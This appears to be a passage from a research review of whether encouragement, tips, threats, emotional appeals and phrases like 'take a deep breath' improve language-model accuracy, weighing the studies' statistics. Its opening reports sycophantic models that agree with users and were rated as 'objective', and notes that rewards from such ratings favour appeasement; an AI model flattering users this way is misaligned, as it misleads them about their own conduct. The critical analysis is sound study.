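The effects were in the same direction but smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. In the live chat, participants felt about 25% more in the right after talking to the agreeable model and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict contained an apology or admission of fault in 75% of cases after critical replies and 50% after agreeable ones. Changing the tone from warm to machine-like made no significant difference to people's judgements. Telling them that a reply came from an AI also made no significant difference, although they trusted it less and rated it lower than when they believed a person had written it.

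The experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference arose because agreement made people more certain and how much because criticism made them less certain. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes studies that include a neutral model, designed to present several perspectives without taking a side. Two of those studies also include a model that challenges the user.

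The quality ratings matter for training too, because a reward based on them would favour agreement. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, but they didn't train a model on the ratings. One conversation also doesn't show whether the preference lasts. ChatGPT's trial users liked the April update, but within two days of its full release OpenAI could see from user feedback and other signs that the update had gone wrong.

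Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. People who mistake agreement for impartial advice may also misjudge whether an answer has improved, which is a reason to be cautious about users' reports that offering a tip helps until someone has checked the answers.

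## Experiments that reported gains from encouragement, tips and emotional appeals

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early experiment with such phrases, reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They began a model's answers with "Let's think step by step" and counted how many more problems it got right. Over the next two years, researchers and users tried other phrases, including encouragement, pleas about the user's career and offers of money. Developers have long since replaced the models used in these experiments, and several of the experiments measured something other than correctness.

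### Asking for the working

Kojima and colleagues formatted each problem as a question followed by an answer, and began the answer with "Let's think step by step". The model continued from there, usually by writing out intermediate working. The researchers then added a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that a program could extract the result. In the comparison runs, the model had to answer immediately. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results.

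The main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT series. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set written for schoolchildren. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so changing the prompt led the same model to answer about 400 more of them correctly.

The sentence asks for a method, so it isn't a motivational cue. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and only those that encouraged reasoning helped:

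| Opening words of the answer | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (no phrase) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

The irrelevant sentences control for the added length. Choosing the best of 16 phrases after the fact can't explain the result either, because six of the nine phrases that encouraged reasoning scored above 70%. The exact wording still mattered, since adding "be realistic" lowered the score by eight points.

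The phrase didn't help on every test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below what guessing would score, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to find a usable answer in the model's text. When the researchers asked for the result with the words "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. The arithmetic gains remained after the same change.

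Preference training can't be the reason the phrase worked. Kojima and colleagues don't establish whether text-davinci-002 had received it, but they also found large gains in two base models. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, and the original GPT-3 also improved greatly. Small models gained little or nothing.

### How a search found "take a deep breath"

A year later, Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) automated the search for better phrases. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, they used one model to propose phrases and another to attempt problems with each phrase added to the prompt. They scored each phrase by the second model's accuracy.

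In each round, the researchers showed the first model the 20 best phrases so far, listed with their scores from worst to best, and three sample problems that marked where the phrase would go. They asked it eight times for a new phrase that would score as high as possible, then scored the new phrases and added the results to the list for the next round. A search normally ran for 200 rounds. To limit computation, they had the second model solve the same 3.5% of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, or about 260, throughout the search.

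The search on GSM8K started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the 260 training problems. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% in round 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in round 6. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" appeared in round 107 and scored 80.2%. By then the search had tried up to 850 phrases. The hundred or so rounds after round 6 had added two points, or about five problems.

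Yang and colleagues then measured accuracy on the full GSM8K test set. The table gives their results for two models, with a dash where they didn't report a score.

| Phrase | PaLM 2-L (base model) | text-bison (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| (no phrase) | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| Let's work this out in a step by step way… | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% | 64.4% |
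| Let's do the math! | 76.3% | – |
| Break this down. | 79.9% | – |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% | – |

A tuned version of PaLM 2-L proposed the phrase in the last row, but the score comes from the pre-trained PaLM 2-L, a base model with no preference training whose effects the phrase could counteract. The result therefore can't by itself show an effect of RLHF, although the press and many users took it to mean that chatbots do better when someone calms or encourages them.

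Yang and colleagues put the "take a deep breath" sentence at the start of PaLM 2-L's answer, as though the model had already written it, whereas someone using a chat model would type it in the request. A base model can be very sensitive to how an answer begins, even when the opening words suggest no method and offer no encouragement. In another search with PaLM 2-L, accuracy on the training problems was 32.2% with no phrase, 61.3% with "Here you go:" and 75.1% with "Let's do it:".

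The researchers set aside no separate validation problems. For each pair of models, they reported the phrase with the highest test accuracy, which favours phrases that scored well by luck. On 1,319 problems, picking the best of 20 equally good phrases would typically inflate its score by no more than about two points. The winner's lead over "Let's think step by step" is much larger than that, at 8.4 points, or about 110 problems. Its lead over "Break this down." is only four problems, so the test can't show which of the two is better.

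The full sentence therefore probably did work better than "Let's think step by step" for this model, but it's unclear whether the deep breath contributed. "Break this down." did as well without it, and small changes of wording had much larger effects. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" gave only 49.4%, 22 points below the similar phrase by Kojima and colleagues. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison of the full sentence with "Work on this problem step-by-step" alone, which would isolate the effect of the breath.

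The phrase also helped PaLM 2-L on other problems. It scored 95.3% on MultiArith, compared with 85.7% for "Let's think step by step", and 54.3% on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, compared with 44.9%. The researchers didn't show that it helped another model. Searches with text-bison, which Google had tuned to follow instructions, produced different winners. The best, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", scored 68.5%, only 4.1 points above "Let's think step by step". The two models also ranked phrases differently. The wordy paraphrase in the table's second row was 13 points worse than "Let's think step by step" with PaLM 2-L, but slightly better with text-bison.

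### Eleven emotional phrases

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested emotional appeals in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote 11 phrases based on psychological theories of motivation and added them, one at a time, to the end of a request. They called this method EmotionPrompt. The best-known phrase is "This is very important to my career." Others told the model to take pride in its work or to see challenges as opportunities for growth.

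Some of the 11 phrases are more than motivational cues. One asks for a confidence score, another asks for a score and the main reasons for the answer, and a third suggests taking another look. Any of these could improve an answer by changing what the model writes, regardless of the phrase's emotional content.

Li and colleagues tested six models (Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4) on 24 simple language tasks, such as extracting a word's first letter or finding a rhyme, and 21 harder tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench. Most tasks had 100 test items. Their main result was a relative improvement of 8.00% on the simple tasks and 115% on BIG-Bench.

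The averages across the six models look much less impressive. This table gives accuracy for the simple tasks, and BIG-Bench scores on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance. "Automatic" prompts are task instructions that a language model wrote.

| Tasks and prompts | No phrase | Average of the 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
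| Simple, human-written, with five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Simple, automatic | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| Simple, automatic, with five examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, automatic | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

Both headline figures come from the last column. The best phrase improved the four simple set-ups by 7.0%, 9.2%, 7.4% and 8.4%, an average of 8.0%. On BIG-Bench, it improved the human-written prompts by 17% and the automatic ones by 213%, an average of 115%. The 213% is a rise of about five points from a score barely above guessing. Using the middle column instead of the last reduces the gain on the simple tasks from 8.0% to 2.2%.

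Li and colleagues picked the best phrase after seeing the results, and their description doesn't say clearly whether they picked once for each model or separately for each task. Picking separately for each task could inflate the results a lot. Suppose 11 phrases have no real effect, but each changes whether the answer is right on 10 of a task's 100 items, with each change as likely to help as to hurt. The best of the 11 would appear to raise accuracy by about five points. If the researchers picked only once for each model, after averaging over 24 tasks, the same kind of luck would add about one point.

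The middle column is the relevant one for a user who must choose a phrase in advance. On the human-written simple tasks without examples, the average phrase helped three models and hurt the other three. The score of GPT-4, the strongest model, fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. With five worked examples in the prompt, all six models improved, by an average of two points. Li and colleagues didn't test neutral sentences of similar length, so even this small gain may not be due to emotion. The career phrase did best on the simple tasks but poorly on BIG-Bench, where the best phrase asked for reasons and a confidence score. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter* (2026) later found that fixed emotional openings usually change accuracy only slightly, by amounts that vary with the task and model.

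Li and colleagues also report that "Let's think step by step" cut GPT-4's accuracy on the simple tasks from 80.75% to 59.72%. Many of these tasks call for a single word or letter, so they need little reasoning, and the extra text may have made answers harder to match automatically. A phrase that scores higher than the step-by-step prompt on such tasks may therefore not have improved the model's reasoning.

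On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues claim average gains of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness, as judged by two language models trained for the purpose. These figures match the average gains in percentage points if one picks the best phrase separately for each of three models and each measure, so the two gains may come from different phrases. When ChatGPT had to give a confidence score, its informative answers rose from 53% to 94%, but its truthful ones fell from 75% to 61%. One of the "are you sure" phrases made all of Vicuna's answers truthful but none of them informative, perhaps because the model avoided saying anything definite. Averaged over all 11 phrases, truthfulness rose by about three points and informativeness fell by about five.

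For questions without a single right answer, the researchers used human ratings. GPT-4 answered 30 questions with and without an emotional phrase, and 106 people, most of them students, rated both answers from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. Ratings were 10.9% higher on average with the phrases. Ten of the questions came from TruthfulQA, 15 raised sensitive social topics and five asked for a poem or a summary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings varied widely. The large number of raters also makes the result look more reliable than it is, because they all judged the same 30 pairs of answers. Adding raters would measure opinion of those answers more precisely, but only more questions, and more answers to each, can show how often the phrases help.

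The published examples suggest another reason for the higher ratings. When the question was whether AIDS patients are unworthy of sympathy, GPT-4's answer was one short paragraph rejecting the idea. With a phrase added to the prompt, the answer still rejected the idea, but it also included a statement of confidence and five numbered reasons. Earlier studies found that people tend to prefer longer answers and lists, so an answer like this can earn a higher rating without being more accurate. In another example, about Western and Chinese culture, the answer with the phrase describes Western culture twice and doesn't describe Chinese culture at all, yet Li and colleagues present it as a more responsible account of both.

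### The $200 tip

The practice of offering tips grew out of a joke. According to Cecily Mauran's Mashable article *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, the programmer Theia Vogel joked online in late 2023 that ChatGPT had asked for a tip for checking some code. Another user suggested testing whether a tip would improve its work, so Vogel tried it.

Vogel asked for the code for a simple neural network and added a sentence that either said there would be no tip or offered $20 or $200 for a perfect solution. Vogel repeated the experiment five times, according to eDiscovery Today's *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (2023). According to figures carried by the news aggregator CryptoRank, answers were 11% longer than the baseline with the $200 offer, 6% longer with the $20 offer and 2% shorter with the statement that there would be no tip. The baseline was presumably the request with no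 mention of a tip.

Vogel measured only the length of the responses, but the news site Windows Central reported that *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* if users pretend to tip it. Length had some practical value at the time, since users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy, and a programmer who wants a complete file may well prefer a longer answer. But longer code can also contain more mistakes, and nobody reported running the code.

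Five answers per offer is also a very small sample. If the length of individual answers typically varies by 15%, two averages of five answers will typically differ by about 9% by chance. The gap between the refusal and the $200 offer was about 13%. Answers got longer as the offers got larger, which makes the result look stronger than it is, because three conditions would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

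CryptoRank's article also describes a test in which ChatGPT listed the best films of 2023. When offered a $200 tip, it gave two top-ten lists from different websites. This answer was longer, but whether it was better depends on whether the user wanted two lists.

### A tip among 26 principles

Within weeks, *Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3.5/4* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) included tipping in a list of 26 "principles" for writing prompts. The sixth is to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" and the tenth is to include the words "You will be penalized". Most of the others are unrelated to motivation, such as naming the intended audience, giving examples, breaking up complex tasks or asking for step-by-step thinking.

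The researchers tried the principles on seven models, from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to GPT-4. For each principle, they selected 20 questions by hand and had people compare one answer generated with the principle to one generated without it. They used simpler questions to judge quality and harder reasoning problems to judge correctness. For GPT-4, they report average improvements of 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy.

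Those averages cover all the principles that applied, so they don't measure the effect of a tip. The paper's opening example doesn't isolate the tip either, because it combines the offer with a request for a simple explanation. With only 20 questions, the result for any one principle is also very imprecise. If answers improved on about half of them, the margin of error would be roughly 22 percentage points either way.

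The quality figure is also hard to interpret. Bsharat and colleagues define it as a percentage increase in quality, but they also write that one principle improved every question it was applied to, which suggests that they counted the share of questions with a better answer. If so, 57.7% should be compared with about 50%, because a judge who never declares a tie would rate the second of two answers to the same prompt as better about half the time.

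Some of the principles changed the task itself. In one example, the original prompt asked for a short paragraph on climate change, while the revised one also asked for "differing viewpoints". GPT-4 then added that some people think human influence may be less significant than is generally believed. Bsharat and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the two answers respond to different requests. In an example of improved correctness, GPT-4 first called the advice "If you have work, just start working" helpful, then called it unhelpful after seeing three labelled examples. This doesn't clearly show an improvement either, because reasonable people could defend both answers.

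Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited selection of questions and that other judges might reach different conclusions. Their work is a useful catalogue of prompting habits from 2023. Many of those habits give the model information it needs, so there is good reason to expect them to help. Offering a tip adds no such information, and an average that combines it with other habits can't show whether the tip helped.

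### Tips, fines and death threats

In 2024, the data scientist Max Woolf tried to settle whether incentives help by using a task a program could score. He asked GPT-3.5 for stories exactly 200 characters long, which is hard for a model that produces text in tokens of varying length. Most stories missed the target, which left plenty of room for an incentive to improve the results.

Woolf tested nine rewards and nine penalties, with 100 stories for each. The rewards ranged from a $500 tip to world peace and a mother's pride, and the penalties from a fine to death, with one death threat in capital letters. He scored each set by its average squared error in length, so a story 100 characters too long counted four times as heavily as one 50 characters too long. He also tested whether the lengths were distributed differently from those of stories written without an incentive.

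Some incentives seemed to help. World peace did best among the rewards, and the death threat worked much better in capitals than in ordinary type. Most of the 18 distributions, though, didn't differ clearly from the one without an incentive. A few did, but about one would do so by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so Woolf didn't treat them as proof.

He then paired the rewards with the penalties, including the option of neither, which gave 100 combinations. He generated 30 stories for each, then selected the six best combinations and generated 200 new stories for each of those. For all six, the new stories were still close to the target length on average, but most of the combinations again showed no clear difference in distribution when tested. All the stories also had the same four subjects, so the results might not hold for other requests.

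Woolf ran a second experiment on writing quality, because keeping to a length is only one part of a good answer. GPT-4 wrote a short news article for each of the 100 combinations, and then, in a separate prompt that told it to act as a newspaper editor, estimated the probability that the article needed no edits. No reward or penalty stood out. The top-scoring article came from a prompt that combined the promise of a proud mother with the threat of losing a job, both of which had done badly on story length. Another high-scoring article came from a prompt with no reward or penalty. Woolf suspected that tips had some effect but called the evidence inconclusive. Larger tests have since found little support for a general benefit.

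## Larger tests and replications of the accuracy claims

Woolf tested incentives on the length of short stories and on articles that another model judged, so these tests don't show whether a phrase makes a model correct more often. Since 2024, several groups have tried such phrases on hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, and average accuracy has hardly changed. For a few models, a phrase clearly changed accuracy, sometimes for the worse.

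### Emotional phrases on new questions

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, first reanalyzed the scores that Li and colleagues had published for their 11 emotional phrases. They averaged the phrases instead of taking the best one, which reduced the relative improvement to 2.58% overall. For BIG-Bench they reported 4.42%, compared with the headline figure of 115%. The 4.42% matches the improvement for human-written prompts alone and leaves out the prompts written by a language model, where even the average phrase more than doubled a score that started barely above guessing.

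In June 2024 the researchers ran a test on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They selected 150 tasks from each of five reasoning benchmarks, choosing by hand because many benchmark questions contain mistakes. In CommonsenseQA, for example, a simple program found punctuation faults in 10.9% of the questions. Each of the 750 tasks received one emotional phrase picked at random, so nobody could choose the best-performing phrase afterwards. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of solving the task.

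Performance was 1% higher with the phrases. If the phrases had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four (p = 0.74). Among the 30 results across models and benchmarks, the biggest gain was 8.7 points (13 questions out of 150), for the smaller Llama on CommonsenseQA, and it was not statistically significant.

With 150 questions, a single result has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit for one model on one benchmark. But it did detect some effects. When the researchers repeated the whole question before letting the model answer, both Llama models improved significantly, while the other four didn't.

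"Let's think step by step" also made no overall difference, despite its large effect on text-davinci-002 in 2022. Newer models often write out their reasoning without being asked, so the phrase adds less. GPT-4o's average answer grew from 531 to 931 characters, but its accuracy changed by only 0.01%. On StrategyQA, the phrase cut the larger Llama's accuracy by 11.3 points. Because a phrase's effect can change this much in two years, the other phrases are worth retesting on newer models too.

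### Tips from nothing to $1,000

Vogel's joke about tipping also led to a proper accuracy test. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) reports a December 2023 test of four models on 11,000 items from 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, judging grammar and solving mathematical word problems. The prompts ended with an offer of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 "for a perfect response", or with a statement that there would be no tip. The models always output their most probable next token.

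| Ending of the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a tip | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest model (first column) gained 10.8 points from a $10 offer and lost 6.5 when told there would be no tip. On 11,000 items, chance can't explain changes of that size. This pattern resembles the behaviour of a worker who cares about money, but the largest Llama (third column) did worse with every offer, and its accuracy fell further as the promised amount rose. ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed.

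Salinas and Morstatter suggest that larger models are more robust to irrelevant words. ChatGPT fits this pattern, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 8.1 points with the $1,000 offer, more than the 13-billion-parameter version did. Because a program extracted the answers, part of the small model's gain could also come from following the requested format more often, which would raise its score without improving its judgement.

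All of these prompts asked for the answer as a Python list, a programming format. Changing the format affected the two strongest models' scores more than tipping did. ChatGPT scored 73.2% when it had to answer in CSV, a plain table format, and 79.6% when it could answer in any form. The largest Llama ranged from 56.2% in XML to 68.8% in JSON, two other data formats. Asking in several formats and taking the most common answer gave ChatGPT 79.9% and the largest Llama 69.3%, higher than either scored with any tip.

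### Threats and bribes on difficult questions

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has claimed that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a Wharton School study (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested this claim as well as the effects of tips and emotional appeals. It used 198 biology, physics and chemistry questions from GPQA Diamond, on which people with a relevant PhD score about 65%, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten possible answers.

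They compared a plain prompt with eight variations. One included the familiar plea that the answer was very important to the user's career. Three contained threats to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR, and two contained offers of a tip, one of $1,000 and the other of a trillion dollars. Another was written as an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The longest included a claim that the model desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and a promise of $1 billion for doing a good job.

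Five models answered every question 25 times under every prompt, giving about 335,000 answers in all. The repetition matters because the models picked tokens at random, so the same prompt could produce different answers. The table shows how many of the eight variations scored significantly higher or lower than the plain prompt.

| Model | Science questions | Engineering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | 4 |
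| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 |

Most of the differences were small. On the science questions, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores with and without the career plea differed by 4.0 points. The email sharply reduced both Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because the models discussed the email instead of answering. The only notable improvement came from the cancer story, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the engineering questions by nearly ten points.

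Besides a motivational cue, that story contains an expert role, an instruction to complete the task fully and a mention of a predecessor killed for not checking its work. Any of these details might have helped by suggesting how to answer. Meincke and colleagues treat the gain as a quirk of one model, since the story produced no comparable improvement in the other four. They conclude that neither threats nor tips meaningfully improve performance overall.

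### How many differences chance would produce

Five models and eight variations make 40 comparisons on each benchmark. At the usual 5% threshold, if no phrase had any effect, the expected number of significant results would be

40 × 0.05 = 2

If the prompt variations had no effect and the 40 comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Meincke and colleagues found five on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions. Under the same assumptions, five or more would occur about 5% of the time, and ten or more about once in 50,000 times. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all eight variations for a given model are compared with the same set of plain-prompt answers. If those answers happened to be unusually good or bad, several variations could appear to differ from them at once.

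Even so, chance probably doesn't explain all 15 differences. Fourteen came from the two Gemini models, and the researchers could see from the answers why the email lowered scores, so the wording evidently affected these models. None of the 32 comparisons for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was significant, although chance alone would produce one or two on average.

A simple safeguard against false positives is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, a result would need a p-value below 0.00125. The career plea's effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash had a p-value of 0.002, so it would narrowly miss this threshold.

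### Large swings on single questions

An average effect near zero could hide large, opposite effects on individual questions. Meincke and colleagues found that a phrase could raise accuracy on a single science question by as much as 36 points, or lower it by as much as 28. On the engineering questions, the extremes were a gain of 28 points and a loss of 35. The researchers say there is no reliable way to predict which questions a phrase will help.

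Some of these swings probably reflect luck. With 25 trials, a 36-point gain means nine more correct answers, such as 17 instead of 8. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the prompt, two sets of 25 trials would still show a gain of nine or more about once in 130 comparisons. The science test included 7,920 single-question comparisons (198 × 8 × 5) between a phrase and the plain prompt. If only a tenth of them involved questions the model got right about half the time, chance would produce around six gains of this size.

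A user who sees one such gain has no reason to expect it again. To find out whether a phrase really helps with a particular question, a researcher would have to re-ask the questions that showed the largest gains. Gains due to chance would mostly disappear in the new trials, leaving the real ones.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter* first tested fixed emotions on Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each question began with a short sentence expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The six benchmarks covered mathematics, medicine, general reasoning, reading, common sense and social situations. The study then built on the idea of question-level effects by training a small network to choose an emotion for each question.

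Adding an emotional sentence to the prompt changed most scores little. The effects varied most on the social questions, and an emotion that helped one model could hurt another. On medical questions, strengthening any of the emotions, such as changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid", made little further difference. In a separate test of 219 medical questions, emotional sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

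The changes were small in the detailed results for GSM8K, which also include the open model GPT-OSS. Of 24 combinations of model and emotion, ten scored above the plain question, 13 below it and one the same. Happiness was the only emotion that raised all four models' scores, but the largest gain was 0.23 points, about three problems out of 1,319. The largest loss was 1.8 points, when the prompt expressed anger to GPT-OSS. Rewriting the problem itself lowered scores more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points, though some rewrites may have changed the problem or made it less clear.

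To train the network that chose emotions, the researchers put every training question to a model six times, once with each emotion. An emotion received a reward of 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The network then learned to match these weights:

weight of an emotion = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all six emotions

When fear alone produced the right answer, it received 35% of the weight and each of the other five emotions received 13%. When all six succeeded or all six failed, each received a sixth, so the network learned only from questions where the emotion made a difference. For a new question, the network picked one emotion, and the chat model answered once.

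On five benchmarks, this method did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions, and often better. The researchers conclude that the network can use differences between questions to choose an emotion, and that choosing this way gives more reliable gains than leaving emotion out. If they are right, chance may not explain all the swings in the Wharton experiment.

A simpler explanation is possible, however. If anger usually hurts a particular model and happiness usually does no harm, a network that always chose happiness would beat the average of the six emotions without learning anything about individual questions. Comparing the network with the single emotion that did best in training would test this. The method is also of little use to an ordinary user, because training the network requires a large set of questions with known answers.

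### Offering 23 models a bonus

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of payment, by economists who wanted to know whether participants in online experiments could get a chat model to do their work. They tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort. Each model attempted every task 20 times under each of five prompts.

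The control prompt asked the model to be as accurate as possible and didn't mention money. A second prompt offered a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and a third stated that there would be no payment. The last two repeated these payment messages and told the model that it was a human participant in an experiment.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Control | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
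| $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Human participant, no payment | 68.6% |
| Human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

Belotti and colleagues checked whether gains for some models had cancelled out losses for others. For most combinations of model and task, the bonus changed the number of correct answers by at most two out of 20. A model that did better with the bonus on one task often did worse on another, and the pattern changed when the prompt called the model a human.

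In their statistical model, the estimated difference between offering the bonus and stating that there is no payment is 0.045 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.070. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about one point in average accuracy to a gain of about two, so an average benefit of five or ten points on these tasks is very unlikely. Some p-values in the appendix exceed 1, which is impossible, but the estimates and standard errors support this conclusion.

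Half of the tasks left little room for improvement. The models added three numbers correctly every time and averaged over 95% across the four easiest tasks. They did much worse at counting zeros in a grid (27.2%) and solving small Sudoku puzzles (25.0%), so a bonus could have helped more there. But Belotti and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model used more than 2,048 tokens, including reasoning. A model that worked longer on a puzzle because it was offered money might have reached this limit and failed. The experiment therefore can't rule out a benefit that depends on longer reasoning.

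Smaller experiments can easily make a prompt's wording seem to matter more. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) promised GPT-OSS-20B praise either for hedging when unsure or for being confident and concise. With extensive reasoning, the model solved 19 of 24 mathematics problems when promised praise for hedging and 16 when promised praise for confidence and concision, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. With less reasoning, it solved 15 under both prompts. A difference of three answers could easily be due to chance, and the promise of praise also told the model what kind of answer to give.

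### Deep breaths, encouragement and rudeness

An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2025 compared nine opening messages on six open models and reported that "Take a deep breath, slow down, and answer calmly" was the most reliable. The Wharton researchers didn't test this phrase, so the two results don't directly conflict.

The forum experiment used the same 198 science questions but asked each one only once, giving 198 answers per model and phrase, compared with 4,950 for the Wharton researchers. It also reported relative changes, so a gain of 13.5% could mean a rise in accuracy from 20% to 22.7%.

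With the breathing message, the median relative change was −2.3% on the science questions, +1.0% on Python programming and +2.4% on TruthfulQA. The typical standard errors were 8.6%, 2.8% and 4.0%, so all three changes were smaller than one standard error. The strongest support for the message came from the two Llama models, which had a median gain of 13.5%. But they also gained 18.1% when told to respond immediately and prioritise speed, and 11.6% from an irrelevant message about somebody's grandmother, so calmness is unlikely to be the cause.

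Encouragement hasn't produced a clear gain either. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added emotional messages to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. Encouraging messages written by people raised accuracy from 91% to 93%, and those written by a model raised it from 89% to 89.5%. Anger and insecurity changed almost nothing. Patel and colleagues write in the abstract that positive emotions make answers more accurate, but they ran no significance tests and call the benefit uncertain in the paper itself. Accuracy without any emotional message ranged from 89% to 93% across their comparisons, a wider spread than any of the gains.

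*Mind Your Tone* (2025) reported that rude prompts gave better results than polite ones, but suggested that tone might not affect more advanced models. It also cites earlier results in which GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 73.86% to 79.09% across eight levels of politeness. The lowest and highest scores came from neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale, and scores for the rudest and most polite prompts differed by less than a percentage point. This pattern is better explained by sensitivity to particular wording than by a steady effect of politeness.

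*Mind Your Tone* (2026) found small and inconsistent effects of tone in two Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with a neutral tone. The smaller Flash Lite did slightly better with a mildly polite or mildly rude tone than with a neutral one, but it did worse with an extremely rude tone than with either mild one.

Such a difference can easily arise from variation between runs. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone, averaging 88.70% with polite prompts and 89.04% with rude ones, a difference of about two questions. Individual runs with the same polite prompts ranged from 88.25% to 89.65%, so a researcher who ran each tone once could have found an advantage for either.

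### Tests on later models

A non-significant result may only mean that a test was too small. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used this method with 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Leading models scored 97–99% whether they were given no special prompt, an expert persona or a required format, and the differences were small enough to count as negligible. The test couldn't establish equivalence for smaller models, whose scores varied more. The prompts contained no tips or threats, and scores near 100% left little room for improvement, but an equivalence test is better suited than a significance test to showing that a phrase has no useful effect.

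Two studies included models released after those in *Artificial Effort*, but neither used a standard test of accuracy, so they can't show whether a tip or threat would help such models with mathematics or science. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models including GPT-6 made decisions as auditors while a senior colleague or a client's finance chief pressed for a particular judgement. Adding a hint of a promotion or a job never made the models more likely to give in.

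Wang and Song (*When the Text Is Silent*, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on a task where the right answer was often that the text gave no answer. They wrote short descriptions containing the names of 995 public figures, then asked the models to give each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. In one description, Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna gave her occupation as entertainment, which is true of the singer but has no support in the text.

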